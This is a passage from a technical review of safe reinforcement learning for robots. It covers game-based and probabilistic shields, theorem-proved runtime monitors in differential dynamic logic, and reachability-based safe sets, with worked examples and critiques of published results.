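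The environment has no choices in this example, but it does in one by Alshiekh and colleagues. A controller opens and closes the inlet valve of a 100-litre tank. Each second, the environment chooses an inflow of 1 to 2 litres if the valve is open, and an outflow of 0 to 1 litres. The tank must not overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for three seconds. The resulting game has 602 states, and the shield won't let the valve open when the tank contains more than 93 litres. With the fastest inflow and no outflow, three seconds add 6 litres, so a tank at 93 litres reaches 99, the highest whole number the specification permits.

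### Before or after the learner's choice

A *preemptive* shield gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from. A *post-posed* shield lets the learner choose first and replaces the action only if it is unsafe. The learner can also submit several ranked actions, and the shield then executes the highest-ranked safe one.

When a post-posed shield replaces an unsafe action, the learner still needs a reward for the action it chose, even though the robot never carried it out. Alshiekh and colleagues propose either penalizing the rejected action or giving it the reward that the replacement earned. With the second method, an unsafe action can become part of the learned policy. Suppose the robot in cell 2 at speed 1 keeps choosing to accelerate, and the shield always brakes instead. The learner credits acceleration with the results of braking, and if those are good, acceleration may end up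 with the highest value in the table. Without the shield, the robot would then accelerate over the ledge.

A penalty makes unsafe actions in the final policy less likely, but Alshiekh and colleagues note that it doesn't rule them out, and they conclude that a post-posed shield has to stay on after training. A preemptive shield can also leave unsafe actions in the policy, because the learner never tries the blocked actions and so never updates their table entries. If all entries start at zero and every step gives a negative reward, the tried actions end up with negative values, and the robot would prefer the blocked ones once the shield is removed.

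Neither kind of shield needs to know how the learner works. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that a shield interferes minimally for a given abstraction. It blocks an action only if there is at least one environment, consistent with the abstraction and the robot's observations so far, in which the learner could no longer rule out a violation after taking that action. The blocked action may still be harmless in the robot's actual environment.

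The second claim is that shielding preserves convergence. The MDP and the shield together form a new MDP, so any algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs also converges with a shield. The argument has conditions:

- The states and actions are discrete.
- The learner can observe the shield's state as well as the robot's.
- If every action in the learner's ranking is unsafe, the shield picks the replacement from a probability distribution that doesn't change over time.

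The second condition conflicts with an advantage claimed in the paper, that a learner behind a post-posed shield needn't know the shield exists. In the tank example, the shield lets the learner close the valve if it has been open for three seconds but overrules the same choice if it has been open for one. A learner that sees only the water level therefore gets different results from the same action in the same state, which breaks the Markov assumption. The paper identifies an exception for shields that need no memory, such as the ledge shield, which blocks actions based only on the robot's cell and speed.

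The learner converges to the best policy that the shield allows. If the abstraction is too cautious, that policy can be much worse than the best safe policy in the real environment.

### Tests in simulation

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in four kinds of simulation:

| Task | Learner | Requirement | Time to compute the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 9 grid with four bombs | Q-learning with a table | no crashes into walls, no more than two steps in a row on a bomb | 2 s |
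| 15 × 9 grid with a moving opponent | Q-learning with a table | no crashes into walls or the opponent | 0.6 s |
| Car driving around a block | deep Q-network | no crashes into walls | 2 s |
| *Seaquest*, a submarine game | deep Q-network | surface before the oxygen runs out, but not early without rescued divers | not reported |
| Water tank | Q-learning and SARSA, a similar method | limits on water level and valve changes | under 1 s |

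In the grids, the robot had to visit coloured regions in a given order. Only the unshielded learners received negative rewards, and the shielded ones tended to learn faster. In the smaller grid, an unshielded learner with large penalties for unsafe actions never reached the top score, while the shielded learner did. In the larger grid, the only version to find the best path submitted rankings of three actions and received no penalties for the ones the shield rejected.

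Avoiding crashes may not fully explain the faster learning. When the shield overrules a choice, the learner updates at least two table entries instead of one, and up to four when it ranks three actions. An unshielded learner doesn't get these extra updates, so the comparison doesn't separate their effect from that of avoiding crashes.

The car is the test closest to a real robot. It had a continuous position and heading, moved 3 pixels per step, and could turn by at most 7.5 degrees per step. The shield used only which side of the car was within 60 pixels of a wall. At those rates the car's tightest turn has a radius of about 23 pixels, so 60 pixels leave it room to steer away even when it approaches a wall head-on. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training.

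In *Seaquest*, the shield prevented all violations without changing the learner's performance. The shield read the depth, oxygen and number of divers directly from the simulator, while the learner received only the screen image. A shield on a physical robot would depend on sensors for such information. Alshiekh and colleagues used exact models of the environment for the grids, so those grid tests don't show how a shield performs when its abstraction is imprecise.

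### Who supplies the abstraction

Alshiekh and colleagues say the main downside of their method is that it needs an abstraction. They argue that this is unavoidable, since nobody can tell which actions are allowed without some model of what the actions do. But their abstraction requires less knowledge than the MDPs used in probabilistic model checking, because it lists possible outcomes without their probabilities.

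If the model leaves out a possible outcome, however, the guarantee no longer holds. Suppose the floor near the ledge is sometimes wet, so braking may not slow the robot. The shield described above lets the robot enter cell 4 at speed 1 because, in the model, it can stop there, but if braking fails, the robot falls off the ledge.

In less abrupt cases, the rule that the system wins when the environment leaves the abstraction can be unsafe. The algorithm treats the game as won for good, so the shield permits every action from then on, just when the robot has most reason for caution. Engineers could instead use the environment's departure from the abstraction to trigger an alarm or an emergency stop.

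They could also add the wet floor to the abstraction, so that the brakes may fail in any step. Cell 4 at speed 1 is now lost as well, as is cell 3 at speed 2. Since the robot may slide from cell 3 to cell 4 at speed 1, cell 3 at speed 1 is lost too, and the same reasoning works backwards along the whole track. The winning region shrinks to the five states in which the robot stands still, so the shield keeps the robot safe by blocking all movement, and the learner learns nothing.

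If the engineers can establish that the brakes never fail twice in a row, the shield can let the robot drive as far as cell 3 at speed 1, because after one failure the robot can still stop in cell 4. Often, though, they can establish only that failures are rare. If the brakes fail independently with probability 0.01, a robot that drives into cell 3 at speed 1 and then brakes until it stops falls with probability 0.0001. A shield that excludes every possible violation blocks this move just as it would block one that made a fall certain.

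### Bounding the probability of harm

Junges, Jansen and colleagues (2015), in *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for MDPs*, allow a limited risk. They assume that the engineers know the transition probabilities but not the costs of the actions, such as how much fuel a robot uses on each surface. Their method first calculates a *permissive scheduler*, which lists one or more allowed actions for each state. Any policy that keeps to the list reaches a bad state with probability at most $\lambda$. Q-learning then explores using only the listed actions to find the policy with the lowest cost.

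Choosing the list is difficult because actions that are acceptable separately can be dangerous together. In one example, the limit on the probability of reaching the bad state is 0.3, and a robot that takes action $a$ in the first state and $c$ in the second reaches it with probability 0.36. Replacing either action makes the policy safe. The list can contain $a$ or $c$ but not both, and leaving out either one excludes some safe policies. Junges and colleagues prove that the number of such minimal conflicts can grow exponentially with the number of states.

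They give the problem to a constraint solver. For each state $s$ the solver chooses at least one allowed action and a number $p_s$, which is an upper bound on the risk from that state under any permitted policy. With $T(s,a,s')$ for the transition probabilities and $s_0$ for the starting state, the numbers have to satisfy

$$p_{s_0} \leq \lambda, \qquad p_s = 1 \text{ if } s \text{ is bad}, \qquad p_s \geq \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,p_{s'} \text{ for every allowed } a$$

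After the learner has found the best policy on the list, the solver looks for a different list, and the learner continues with that one. The search can stop when the cost is low enough or equals a lower bound that applies to all policies. Given enough time, the search finds the lowest-cost safe policy of the kind it considers.

Junges and colleagues tested a prototype on three simulated problems. A robot had to cross a grid without hitting a janitor who moved at random, a machine had to follow a line, and an explorer had to keep in contact with its controller over unreliable channels. In the janitor problem, which had 625 states and a limit of 0.1, the first list contained the safe policy with the lowest cost. In the largest explorer problem, with 1,495 states, the best policy found after seven lists still had a cost about 7% above the optimum.

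The bound holds throughout training, but it applies to each run separately. With a limit of $\lambda = 0.1$, a robot could hit the janitor about 100 times in 1,000 training runs. Engineers who want few accidents in total need a much smaller $\lambda$, which leaves the robot fewer actions to explore.

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Shielded Decision-Making in MDPs*, used a simpler rule that scales to much larger problems. The value of an action is the highest probability of staying safe after it, assuming the best possible choices from then on. A *δ-shield* allows action $a$ in state $s$ if

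$$\text{val}_s(a) \geq \delta \cdot \max_b \text{val}_s(b)$$

The safest action always passes this test, so the robot always has at least one allowed action. A lower $\delta$ allows more risk. A program can also calculate each state's list separately, which saves a lot of memory.

The paper claims that learners with this shield provably meet safety requirements with high probability, and specifically that they reach a safety level of $\lambda$ if $\delta$ times the best value is at least $\lambda$ in every state. This is wrong because the value of an action is calculated for a robot that behaves as safely as possible afterwards, which the shield doesn't enforce. Suppose a robot can always choose between a careful action with no risk and a hasty one with a 1% risk of a crash. With $\delta = 0.95$, the shield allows the hasty action, whose value is 0.99, and the condition for a 95% safety level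 holds. But a robot that takes the hasty action 100 times in a row crashes with probability $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%.

According to a later version of the paper, a sequence of bad choices may violate the requirement with high probability. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that δ-shields don't guarantee any safety.

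They can still be useful in practice. Jansen and colleagues applied them to the arcade game Pac-Man, in which a player collects dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. They first estimated how the ghosts move by watching them in small mazes. To keep the model manageable, they left out the dots, which have no effect on safety, and this reduced one maze from about $10^{50}$ states to $10^{12}$. The shield looked ten steps ahead. The later version of the paper gives these results for 300 training games:

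| Maze and ghosts | Games won without shield | Games won with shield | Time to compute the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7, one ghost | 4% | 84% | 584 s |
| 17 × 6, two ghosts | 4% | 40% | 1,072 s |
| 17 × 10, three ghosts | 1% | 7% | 3,681 s |
| 27 × 25, four ghosts | 0% | 0% | 19,941 s |

With three or four ghosts, looking ten steps ahead was not enough to keep the player from being surrounded. This is a larger version of the ledge problem, since capture can become unavoidable more than ten steps before it happens. In a simulated warehouse with several forklifts, the share of successful runs rose from 16% to 71% when the shield covered the eight crossings nearest the exit.

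### Why no probabilistic shield can be ideal

The shield of Alshiekh and colleagues is both safe and minimally interfering because it prevents all violations. Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can be both when some risk is acceptable.

Their proof uses a tiny MDP in which a robot starts at a junction that sends it into one of two corridors, each with probability 0.5. Both corridors offer a harmless action and a fatal one, and the limit on the probability of death is 0.5. A policy that takes the fatal action in only one corridor meets the limit, but a policy that takes it in both always kills the robot. When the robot chooses the fatal action in the left corridor, the shield can't observe what the policy would have done in the right one. If the shield blocks the action, it interferes with a policy that meets the limit, but if it allows fatal actions in both corridors, it permits the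 unsafe policy.

A safe shield therefore has to rule out some acceptable policies in advance, as the lists of Junges and colleagues do. Heck and colleagues build such a shield gradually, starting with only the safest actions. After each run, an algorithm checks the choices the learner proposed and adds those that keep the worst-case risk within the limit. The shield remains safe throughout and becomes more permissive with experience, though it may need many recorded choices. Updates must wait until the end of a run, because changing the shield after every step can let unsafe policies through.

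### Shields on robots and in continuous spaces by 2026

All these probabilistic shields need a finite MDP with known or estimated probabilities, and a shield computed from a game needs a finite abstraction. As in model checking, the number of states grows quickly with each continuous variable. The car's shield avoided this growth because it needed only the distance to the nearest wall.

By 2026 researchers had developed shields for continuous spaces, for robots that can't observe the whole state, for groups of robots, and for cases where nobody supplies a model. Heck and colleagues describe the literature on shielding as vast, but Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) report in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* that shielding had so far been demonstrated mainly in small, discrete problems.

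For continuous motion, researchers also use monitors derived from proofs about hybrid systems, and overrides that act at the edge of a safe set. Both can block an action without a list of discrete states. When engineers can't derive the safe set from known physics, they may train a neural network to approximate its boundary, but they must then verify that network. Marzari and colleagues conclude that such methods move the work of verification elsewhere rather than remove it.

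## Theorem proving for robot motion, combined with learning

Theorem proving works without the finite list of states that model checkers and shields computed from games require. For a robot driving towards a wall, an inequality relating its speed to its distance from the wall can separate safe actions from unsafe ones. If a theorem prover confirms that a robot obeying the inequality never hits the wall, a program can check each action a learner proposes against the inequality before the robot takes it.

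### Hybrid programs and differential dynamic logic

Differential dynamic logic (dL), which André Platzer developed for hybrid systems, describes a robot and its surroundings as a *hybrid program*. This is a short program in which some statements are differential equations:

| Statement | Effect |
|---|---|
| $x := \theta$ | set $x$ to the value of $\theta$ |
| $x := *$ | set $x$ to any real number |
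| $?F$ | continue only if $F$ is true |
| $\alpha;\ \beta$ | run $\alpha$, then $\beta$ |
| $\alpha \cup \beta$ | run either $\alpha$ or $\beta$ |
| $\alpha^*$ | repeat $\alpha$ any number of times |
| $\{x' = \theta\ \&\ F\}$ | let $x$ change at the rate $\theta$ for any length of time while $F$ stays true |

Several of these statements leave a choice open, and a proof has to cover every option. If the model lets the robot either accelerate or brake, the proof applies to any policy that picks between the two, including a learned one.

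The formula $[\alpha]\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ is true after every run of $\alpha$, and $\langle\alpha\rangle\varphi$ means that it is true after at least one run. A safety requirement usually has the form

$$\text{init} \rightarrow [(\text{ctrl};\ \text{plant})^*]\,\text{safe}$$

where "ctrl" chooses an action and "plant" is the physical motion until the next choice. KeYmaera is a theorem prover for dL, and KeYmaera X, which came out in 2015, is its successor. KeYmaera breaks a large formula into smaller ones about parts of the program, until only arithmetic remains.

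### When a robot may accelerate

Suppose a robot is driving straight towards a wall at speed $v$. It can accelerate at rate $A$ or brake at rate $B$, and its controller makes a new choice at least once every $\varepsilon$ seconds. Braking to a stop from speed $v$ takes $v/B$ seconds and $v^2/(2B)$ metres.

If the robot accelerates for a whole period first, it covers $\varepsilon v + A\varepsilon^2/2$ metres and reaches the speed $v + A\varepsilon$. It then has to brake from that higher speed, so the total distance it needs is

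$$\varepsilon v + \frac{A\varepsilon^2}{2} + \frac{(v+A\varepsilon)^2}{2B} = \frac{v^2}{2B} + \left(1+\frac{A}{B}\right)\left(\frac{A\varepsilon^2}{2}+\varepsilon v\right)$$

The robot may accelerate if the wall is at least this far away. With $v = 2$, $A = 1$, $B = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, in metres and seconds, the distance is 1 + 1.5 × 1.125, or about 2.69 m.

### A proof by invariant

Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, use this condition in a small model of a train that has to stop before a given point. With $x$ for the robot's position and $w$ for the wall, the same model is

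$$\begin{aligned}\text{ctrl} &\equiv (a := -B)\ \cup\ \left(?\,x + \varepsilon v + \tfrac{A\varepsilon^2}{2} + \tfrac{(v+A\varepsilon)^2}{2B} \leq w;\ a := A\right)\\ \text{plant} &\equiv t := 0;\ \{x'=v,\ v'=a,\ t'=1\ \&\ t \leq \varepsilon \wedge v \geq 0\}\end{aligned}$$

The robot may always brake, but it may accelerate only if the test succeeds. The requirement is that $x \leq w$ after any number of repetitions. A prover can't go through the repetitions one by one, so it needs a *loop invariant*, a formula that is true at the start and that every repetition preserves. The requirement itself doesn't work as an invariant. A robot moving at 2 m/s and 1 cm from the wall satisfies it, but will crash whatever it does. A stronger formula works:

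$$x + \frac{v^2}{2B} \leq w$$

It means that the robot can still stop in time. The proof has four parts:

1. The formula is true at the start, by assumption.
2. It implies $x \leq w$, because $v^2/(2B)$ is never negative.
3. Braking preserves it. The left side changes at the rate $v + (v/B)(-B) = 0$, so it stays constant.
4. Accelerating preserves it. The left side grows during the period, but the test has already checked that its largest possible value is at most $w$.

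The KeYmaera X user may have to supply little more than the invariant. For a similar car model, Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, give a proof script of three steps:

`implyR(1); loop(pos-obsPos > vel^2/(2B), 1); onAll(master)`

The script separates the assumptions from the claim, supplies the invariant, and runs the automatic prover on everything that remains.

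The proof treats $A$, $B$ and $\varepsilon$ as symbols, so it holds for all positive values. Engineers put in the numbers afterwards, and the prover doesn't check whether they match the real robot. If the real brakes manage only $B = 1.5$, the robot in the example needs 3.21 m. A controller that uses $B = 2$ lets the robot accelerate when it is 2.7 m from the wall, and the robot hits the wall at about 1.2 m/s.

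### Ground robots among moving obstacles

Mitsch, Ghorbal and Platzer, in *On Provably Safe Obstacle Avoidance for Autonomous Robotic Ground Vehicles* (2013), applied this kind of proof to robots that drive along curves in two dimensions. They verified the dynamic window algorithm, a common method of avoiding obstacles. It discards every combination of speed and turning rate from which the robot couldn't stop in time, and picks the remaining one that makes the best progress. The proof shows that the robot is safe whichever remaining combination it picks, so a learned policy could make the choice.

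Obstacles in the model can move in any direction at up to a speed $V$. No robot can prevent every collision with them, because an obstacle may drive into a robot that has stopped. Mitsch and colleagues therefore proved *passive safety*, which means that the robot is never moving when a collision happens. Since the obstacle may approach for as long as the robot takes to stop, the robot needs an extra distance of

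$$V\left(\varepsilon + \frac{v + A\varepsilon}{B}\right)$$

In the example, stopping takes up to 1.75 seconds. If people nearby walk at up to 1 m/s, the robot needs 2.69 + 1.75 = 4.44 m before it may accelerate.

A passively safe robot can still stop in front of someone who has no time to react. *Passive friendly safety* also requires it to leave room for the obstacle to stop. If the obstacle reacts within $\tau$ seconds and brakes at a rate of at least $b_o$, the required distance grows by $\tau V + V^2/(2b_o)$. For a person who needs half a second to react and slows down at 1 m/s², this is another metre. The proof is harder because it must also show that the obstacle has at least one way to stop in time, which requires a formula with $\langle\alpha\rangle$.

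Mitsch and colleagues report that KeYmaera carried out 85% of the proof steps automatically. They supplied the invariants by hand and describe them as crucial. Most of the other manual steps were simple arithmetic. Curved motion involves sines and cosines, which can make the arithmetic undecidable, so the team treated the two components of the robot's direction as ordinary variables with their own differential equations.

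The 2013 paper also covers imperfect sensors and brakes. If the measured position can be wrong by up to $U_p$, the robot adds $U_p$ to the distance it requires. If the brakes may deliver only a fraction $U_m$ of their nominal power, the robot replaces $B$ with $U_m B$. In the example, allowing for $U_m = 0.75$ would have given the correct distance of 3.21 m. The proofs hold only if the real errors stay within these limits.

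A longer article, *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016), adds uncertain speed measurements and robots that can't see in every direction. It also proves that a safe robot can still reach its waypoints and get through intersections.

The simplest of the 2016 models is very conservative, because a wall beside the robot restricts it as much as a wall ahead. In a corridor with walls half a metre away on each side, the example robot could accelerate only below about 0.37 m/s. Mitsch and colleagues relax this restriction in later models, which keep track of the curve the robot is following.

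Luckcuck and colleagues list one other KeYmaera project, on the control of surgical robots. KeYmaera's developers report in their *Case Study* that this project produced a machine-checked proof that a new control algorithm is safe for all possible inputs.

### From a proof to a runtime monitor

ModelPlex, an algorithm by Mitsch and Platzer implemented in KeYmaera X, turns a verified model into conditions that a program can check as the robot runs, and produces a proof that they are correct. The conditions contain only arithmetic, so they are quick to evaluate.

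A *controller monitor* checks whether the model allows an action. For the robot and the wall, it accepts braking at any time and accepts acceleration only if the distance is sufficient. A *model monitor* compares the states before and after an action with the differential equations. After $t$ seconds of acceleration, for example, the new speed should be

$$v_{\text{post}} = v_{\text{pre}} + At$$

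and the robot should have moved $v_{\text{pre}}t + At^2/2$ metres. A real speedometer might show 2.49 m/s instead of 2.5, which would violate the equation. Engineers therefore have to include measurement errors in the model, or the monitor will raise alarms constantly.

A model monitor can also detect a fault too late. The robot with weak brakes accelerates exactly as the model predicts, so the monitor detects nothing for the first half-second. During the next half-second the robot brakes, and its speed falls to 1.75 m/s instead of the predicted 1.5 m/s. By then it is 0.51 m from the wall and needs 1.02 m to stop. If it had braked once at a safe distance, the monitor would have detected the fault in time.

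### Justified speculative control

Fulton and Platzer, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (2018), used these monitors to restrict a learner. Their method, *justified speculative control* (JSC), repeats the following steps:

1. Check the latest transition with the model monitor.
2. If it fits the model, let the learner choose among the actions that the controller monitor accepts.
3. If it doesn't fit, let the learner choose any action at all.
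4. Carry out the action, observe the result and update the learner.

In the third step, the "speculation", JSC removes the restrictions on the robot's actions, whereas Simplex designs switch to a verified controller when something goes wrong. Fulton and Platzer argue that once the model has failed, the proof is no longer a reason to prefer the approved actions. On ice, for instance, briefly releasing the brakes may restore the grip that a model of dry road assumes.

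But a learner that has rarely seen such a situation has little basis for choosing well. With the wall 0.51 m away, JSC would allow the robot to accelerate. Continuing to brake wouldn't prevent the crash, but it would reduce the speed of impact. Whether speculation helps depends on how the model has failed, which the monitor doesn't identify.

The main theorem states that every state the learner visits during training is safe, under three conditions:

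- The formula $\text{init} \rightarrow [(\text{ctrl};\ \text{plant})^*]\,\text{safe}$ is valid.
- The robot starts in a state that satisfies "init".
- After every action that "ctrl" allows, the real motion is one that "plant" allows.

Like the shields computed from games, JSC works with any learning algorithm. The theorem also assumes that the robot can observe its complete state. A further result covers the policy after training, if the engineers supply a fallback policy known to be safe.

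Two details limit how far the theorem applies to a physical robot. If the controller monitor rejects every action, the mathematical learning process ends, but a real car keeps moving. Designers therefore need a model in which at least one action, such as braking, is always available. Also, the model monitor checks only the latest transition. After a disturbance, JSC restores the restrictions as soon as one transition fits the model, even if the disturbance has left the robot too close to stop. The theorem doesn't cover that case, because it requires the model to be accurate throughout.

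JSC applies a machine-checked proof about continuous motion to a learner. Fulton and Platzer call it the first approach toward provably safe reinforcement learning, but that claim is too broad, because Junges and colleagues had already proved a bound on the risk of every policy that a learner may try in a finite MDP.

### The cruise-control experiment

Fulton and Platzer tested JSC on a simulated car that follows another car. The learner used Q-learning with a table of discretised distances and relative speeds, and could brake, accelerate or keep its relative speed. The controller monitor applied the braking condition to the gap between the cars. After training, they ran each learned policy from every starting state from which a crash was avoidable:

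| Training steps | Learner | Crashed | Fell behind | Followed steadily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | JSC | 0 | 12,559 | 289 |
| 1,000 | Q-learning | 10,644 | 2,162 | 42 |
| 10,000 | JSC | 0 | 12,538 | 310 |
| 10,000 | Q-learning | 10,462 | 2,291 | 95 |
| 100,000 | JSC | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| 100,000 | Q-learning | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |

JSC never crashed, as the theorem predicts. In Fulton and Platzer's numbers, it fell behind more than five times as often as ordinary Q-learning, although they write that it did so much less often. The proof doesn't rule this out, because a car that drops far back is safe.

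They conclude that JSC learns more efficiently, since it followed steadily from more starting states. Most of that advantage comes from not crashing. Among the runs that didn't crash, JSC followed steadily in 3.7% after 100,000 steps, and ordinary Q-learning in 3.1%. After 10,000 steps, ordinary Q-learning was ahead, with 4.0% against 2.4%. Neither learner had much training, since 100,000 steps amount to about eight for each of the 12,848 starting states.

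In another experiment, the simulator had a 5% chance of reducing the gap between the cars by two units, a change the model didn't include. JSC then crashed from 3, 7 and 5 starting states after the three lengths of training, while ordinary Q-learning crashed from more than 10,500 each time. Occasional errors in the model did little harm in this task, although the theorem no longer applied.

In the last experiment, the learner stopped pursuing its usual reward while it speculated and instead tried to get back to behaviour that fits the model. With a 50% probability of a disturbance, crashes fell from 41 to 34, and with a 5% probability they fell from 3 to 2. These differences are small enough to be due to chance.

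### Several candidate models

In 2019 Fulton and Platzer replaced the single model with a set of candidate models, each with its own proof and monitors. The program discards a model when an observation contradicts it, and the learner may take an action only if it is safe in every remaining model.

Suppose the engineers know that the robot's braking rate is 1, 1.5 or 2 m/s². At first the robot has to assume the weakest brakes, so at 2 m/s it may accelerate only if the wall is at least 4.25 m away. It then brakes for half a second, and its speed drops to 1.25 m/s. The three possible rates would give speeds of 1.5, 1.25 and 1 m/s, so only the middle rate remains, and the required distance at 2 m/s falls to 3.21 m. Unlike a robot using JSC with a wrong model, this one learns about its brakes while it still has room to stop.

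Fulton and Platzer proved that if one of the candidates is accurate, the robot stays safe and the algorithm never discards that candidate. A more active version of the algorithm prefers actions that help eliminate candidates. It eventually removes all the wrong ones with probability 1, if every state offers a safe action that exposes each of them. This is a strong condition, since a robot can't test its brakes while it is standing still.

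If none of the candidate models is accurate, the guarantee no longer holds. With a true braking rate of 1.4 m/s², the speed drops to 1.3 m/s, which rules out all three. The published algorithm then allows every action, because it only requires an action to be safe in all remaining models, and none remain.

Fulton and Platzer created the candidates by writing programs that change a model and its proof script together. One adds a disturbance to the equations and adjusts the controller's safety margin to match. Another makes a stationary obstacle move in a circle, and a third builds a model and a controller from recorded data, without an initial model.

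They tested the method on cruise control with an unknown factor that scaled the car's acceleration and changed between episodes. Over 1,000 training episodes, the new method had no crashes, compared with 204 for JSC, and earned more reward. For this test they translated the monitors by hand from ModelPlex's output into Python, so the machine-checked proof doesn't cover the code that ran.

### Learning the limits from noisy measurements

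A short list of candidate models suits questions such as whether a pedestrian will cross the road, but it suits braking power less well, because braking power can take any value and sensors measure it with noise. The 2025 method by Feng and colleagues lets the model contain unknown quantities, and the shield uses upper and lower bounds on them. As measurements come in, the bounds tighten and the shield allows more actions. The prover checks that tightening the bounds can never make a safe state unsafe.

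Measurements with random errors can't give certainty, so the robot starts with a *safety budget*, a limit on the probability that any of its bounds is wrong. Suppose it measures its braking rate 25 times and gets an average of 1.5 m/s², and the measurement errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s². If it uses 0.001 of its budget, it can rely on a rate of at least 1.44 m/s². At 2 m/s it then needs 3.30 m to accelerate safely, compared with 3.21 m if it knew the rate exactly.

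The learner can decide when to use the budget and which measurements to combine, but it must do so without first seeing their values. Otherwise it could select the readings that make the brakes seem strongest. The main theorem guarantees that a whole run is safe with probability at least $1-\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the initial budget. Once the robot has used up the budget, the bounds stay fixed and the guarantee still holds.

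Feng and colleagues compared an unshielded learner, their adaptive shield, and a shield that never updates its bounds:

| Simulated task | Reward: no shield | Reward: adaptive shield | Reward: fixed shield | Training crashes without shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hilly route | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 111 |
| Train on irregular tracks, accurate sensor | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 103 |
| Train on smoother tracks, noisy sensor | 9.5 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 94 |
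| Robot looking for a bridge at night | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 | 326 |
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 | 987 |

Neither shield allowed any crashes. The adaptive shield recovered most of the reward lost with the fixed one and added at most 15% to training time. In the bridge task, the robot with the adaptive shield learned to approach the river, switch on its lamp and move along the bank until it saw the bridge. With the fixed shield, it could never establish where crossing was safe.

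In all but the first task, each training episode had its own risk budget of $10^{-7}$, so the total probability of an accident over 10,000 episodes is at most 0.1%.

Experts still have to write the model and prove it safe. The four case studies produced 32 proof obligations, of which KeYmaera X could prove 27 automatically or with trivial help. Feng and colleagues estimate that an experienced user can prove each of the other five in under an hour.

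The experts also have to state how the measurement errors behave and how quickly unknown quantities can change. The model for trains on varied tracks includes a maximum rate at which the slope can change. If a real track became steeper faster than that, the train could rely on a bound that was no longer true, and the theorem would not cover the result.

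## Safe sets and Lyapunov functions under uncertain dynamics

A KeYmaera user has to find an inequality that separates safe states from unsafe ones before the prover can check it. Control theorists had other ways to find such a boundary for continuous motion. They could compute the largest safe set numerically with Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, or use Lyapunov's method and look for a quantity that falls at every step. By 2018 researchers had combined both methods with reinforcement learning for systems whose equations of motion they only partly knew.

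### A game against the disturbance

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability starts from a model of the motion, $\dot{x} = f(x,u,d)$, where $x$ is the state, $u$ is the control, and the disturbance $d$ represents everything the model leaves out, such as wind or a worn motor. Engineers choose a bound on $d$ and a function $l(x)$ that is negative in forbidden states. For a quadrotor, $l$ could be the height above the floor.

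The analysis uses a game like the one for computing shields, but over continuous states. The controller chooses $u$ to keep the robot out of forbidden states, and an imaginary opponent chooses $d$, within the bound, to drive the robot into them. The value $V(x)$ is the lowest $l$ that the robot reaches from $x$ when both play optimally, and the safe set consists of the states where $V(x) \geq 0$.

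For a game that ends at time $T$, the value solves the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation:

$$\min\left\{\, l(x)-V(x,t),\;\; \frac{\partial V}{\partial t} + \max_u \min_d \frac{\partial V}{\partial x}\, f(x,u,d) \right\} = 0$$

A program solves it on a grid of states, working backwards from $V(x,T) = l(x)$, and extends $T$ until the values in the safe set stop changing. It also records the best control for each state.

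Suppose a quadrotor is falling at 2 m/s and full thrust can slow it by 5 m/s². It needs 2²/(2 × 5) = 0.4 m to stop. If a disturbance can reduce that deceleration by 1.5 m/s², it needs 2²/(2 × 3.5), or about 0.57 m, so $V$ is its height minus 0.57 m. This is the same stopping-distance argument as for the robot and the wall, but the user does not have to give the program an invariant.

The learner may do anything inside the safe set, but at the edge the program overrides it with the recorded best control. The state moves continuously, so it can't leave the set without crossing the edge, and the rule therefore works with any learning algorithm as long as the bound on $d$ is correct. The design resembles Simplex, with a boundary determined by the best possible fallback controller.

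### How the bound changes the safe set

Suppose a robot is balancing on a rounded ridge. Its distance from the top is $x$, and it falls off if $|x|$ exceeds 5. At each step

$$x_{\text{next}} = 1.2x + u + d, \qquad -1 \leq u \leq 1$$

Without control, the slope increases the distance by 20% per step. A set $|x| \leq c$ is safe if the strongest control at its edge can withstand the largest disturbance $D$:

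$$1.2c - 1 + D \leq c, \qquad \text{so} \qquad c \leq 5(1-D)$$

If the disturbance stays within 0.4, the largest symmetric safe set is $|x| \leq 3$. If data narrow the bound to 0.2, the set grows to $|x| \leq 4$.

This robot moves in discrete steps, so a single step could take it from inside the safe set to outside. With the bound of 0.4, the program must therefore require $|1.2x+u| \leq 2.6$. The learner can then choose any control when the robot is within 1.33 of the top, but only $u=-1$ at $x=3$. With the bound of 0.2, it can choose any control within 2.33 of the top.

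If the narrower bound is wrong and $d = 0.4$ persists, a robot at $x=4$ that uses its strongest control moves to 4.2, 4.44, 4.73 and then 5.07, where it falls. A robot that detects the error at 2.9 can still save itself, but no control can save it from any state beyond 3 unless the disturbance weakens.

### Estimating the disturbance from flight data

The thesis *Guaranteeing safe online machine learning via reachability analysis* applied the override rule with a fixed worst-case bound. In one test, a quadrotor had to keep a ground vehicle in view while learning a model of the vehicle's motion. A fixed bound has to be wide to be credible, which leaves the learner little freedom to choose its own actions.

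In *Reducing Conservativeness in Safety Guarantees by Learning Disturbances Online*, Gillula and Tomlin (2012) let the disturbance bound vary from state to state, estimated it during operation and periodically recomputed the safe set. They used the method to learn an altitude controller on a real quadrotor. They report that the learned controller outperformed their hand-tuned one and that the quadrotor stayed safe throughout.

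Akametalu, Kaynama and colleagues objected in *Reachability-Based Safe Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2014) that this method had no principled way to handle outliers and measurement noise, or to estimate the disturbance in states the robot had not visited. They used a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that predicts an unknown function from measurements and gives the uncertainty of each prediction.

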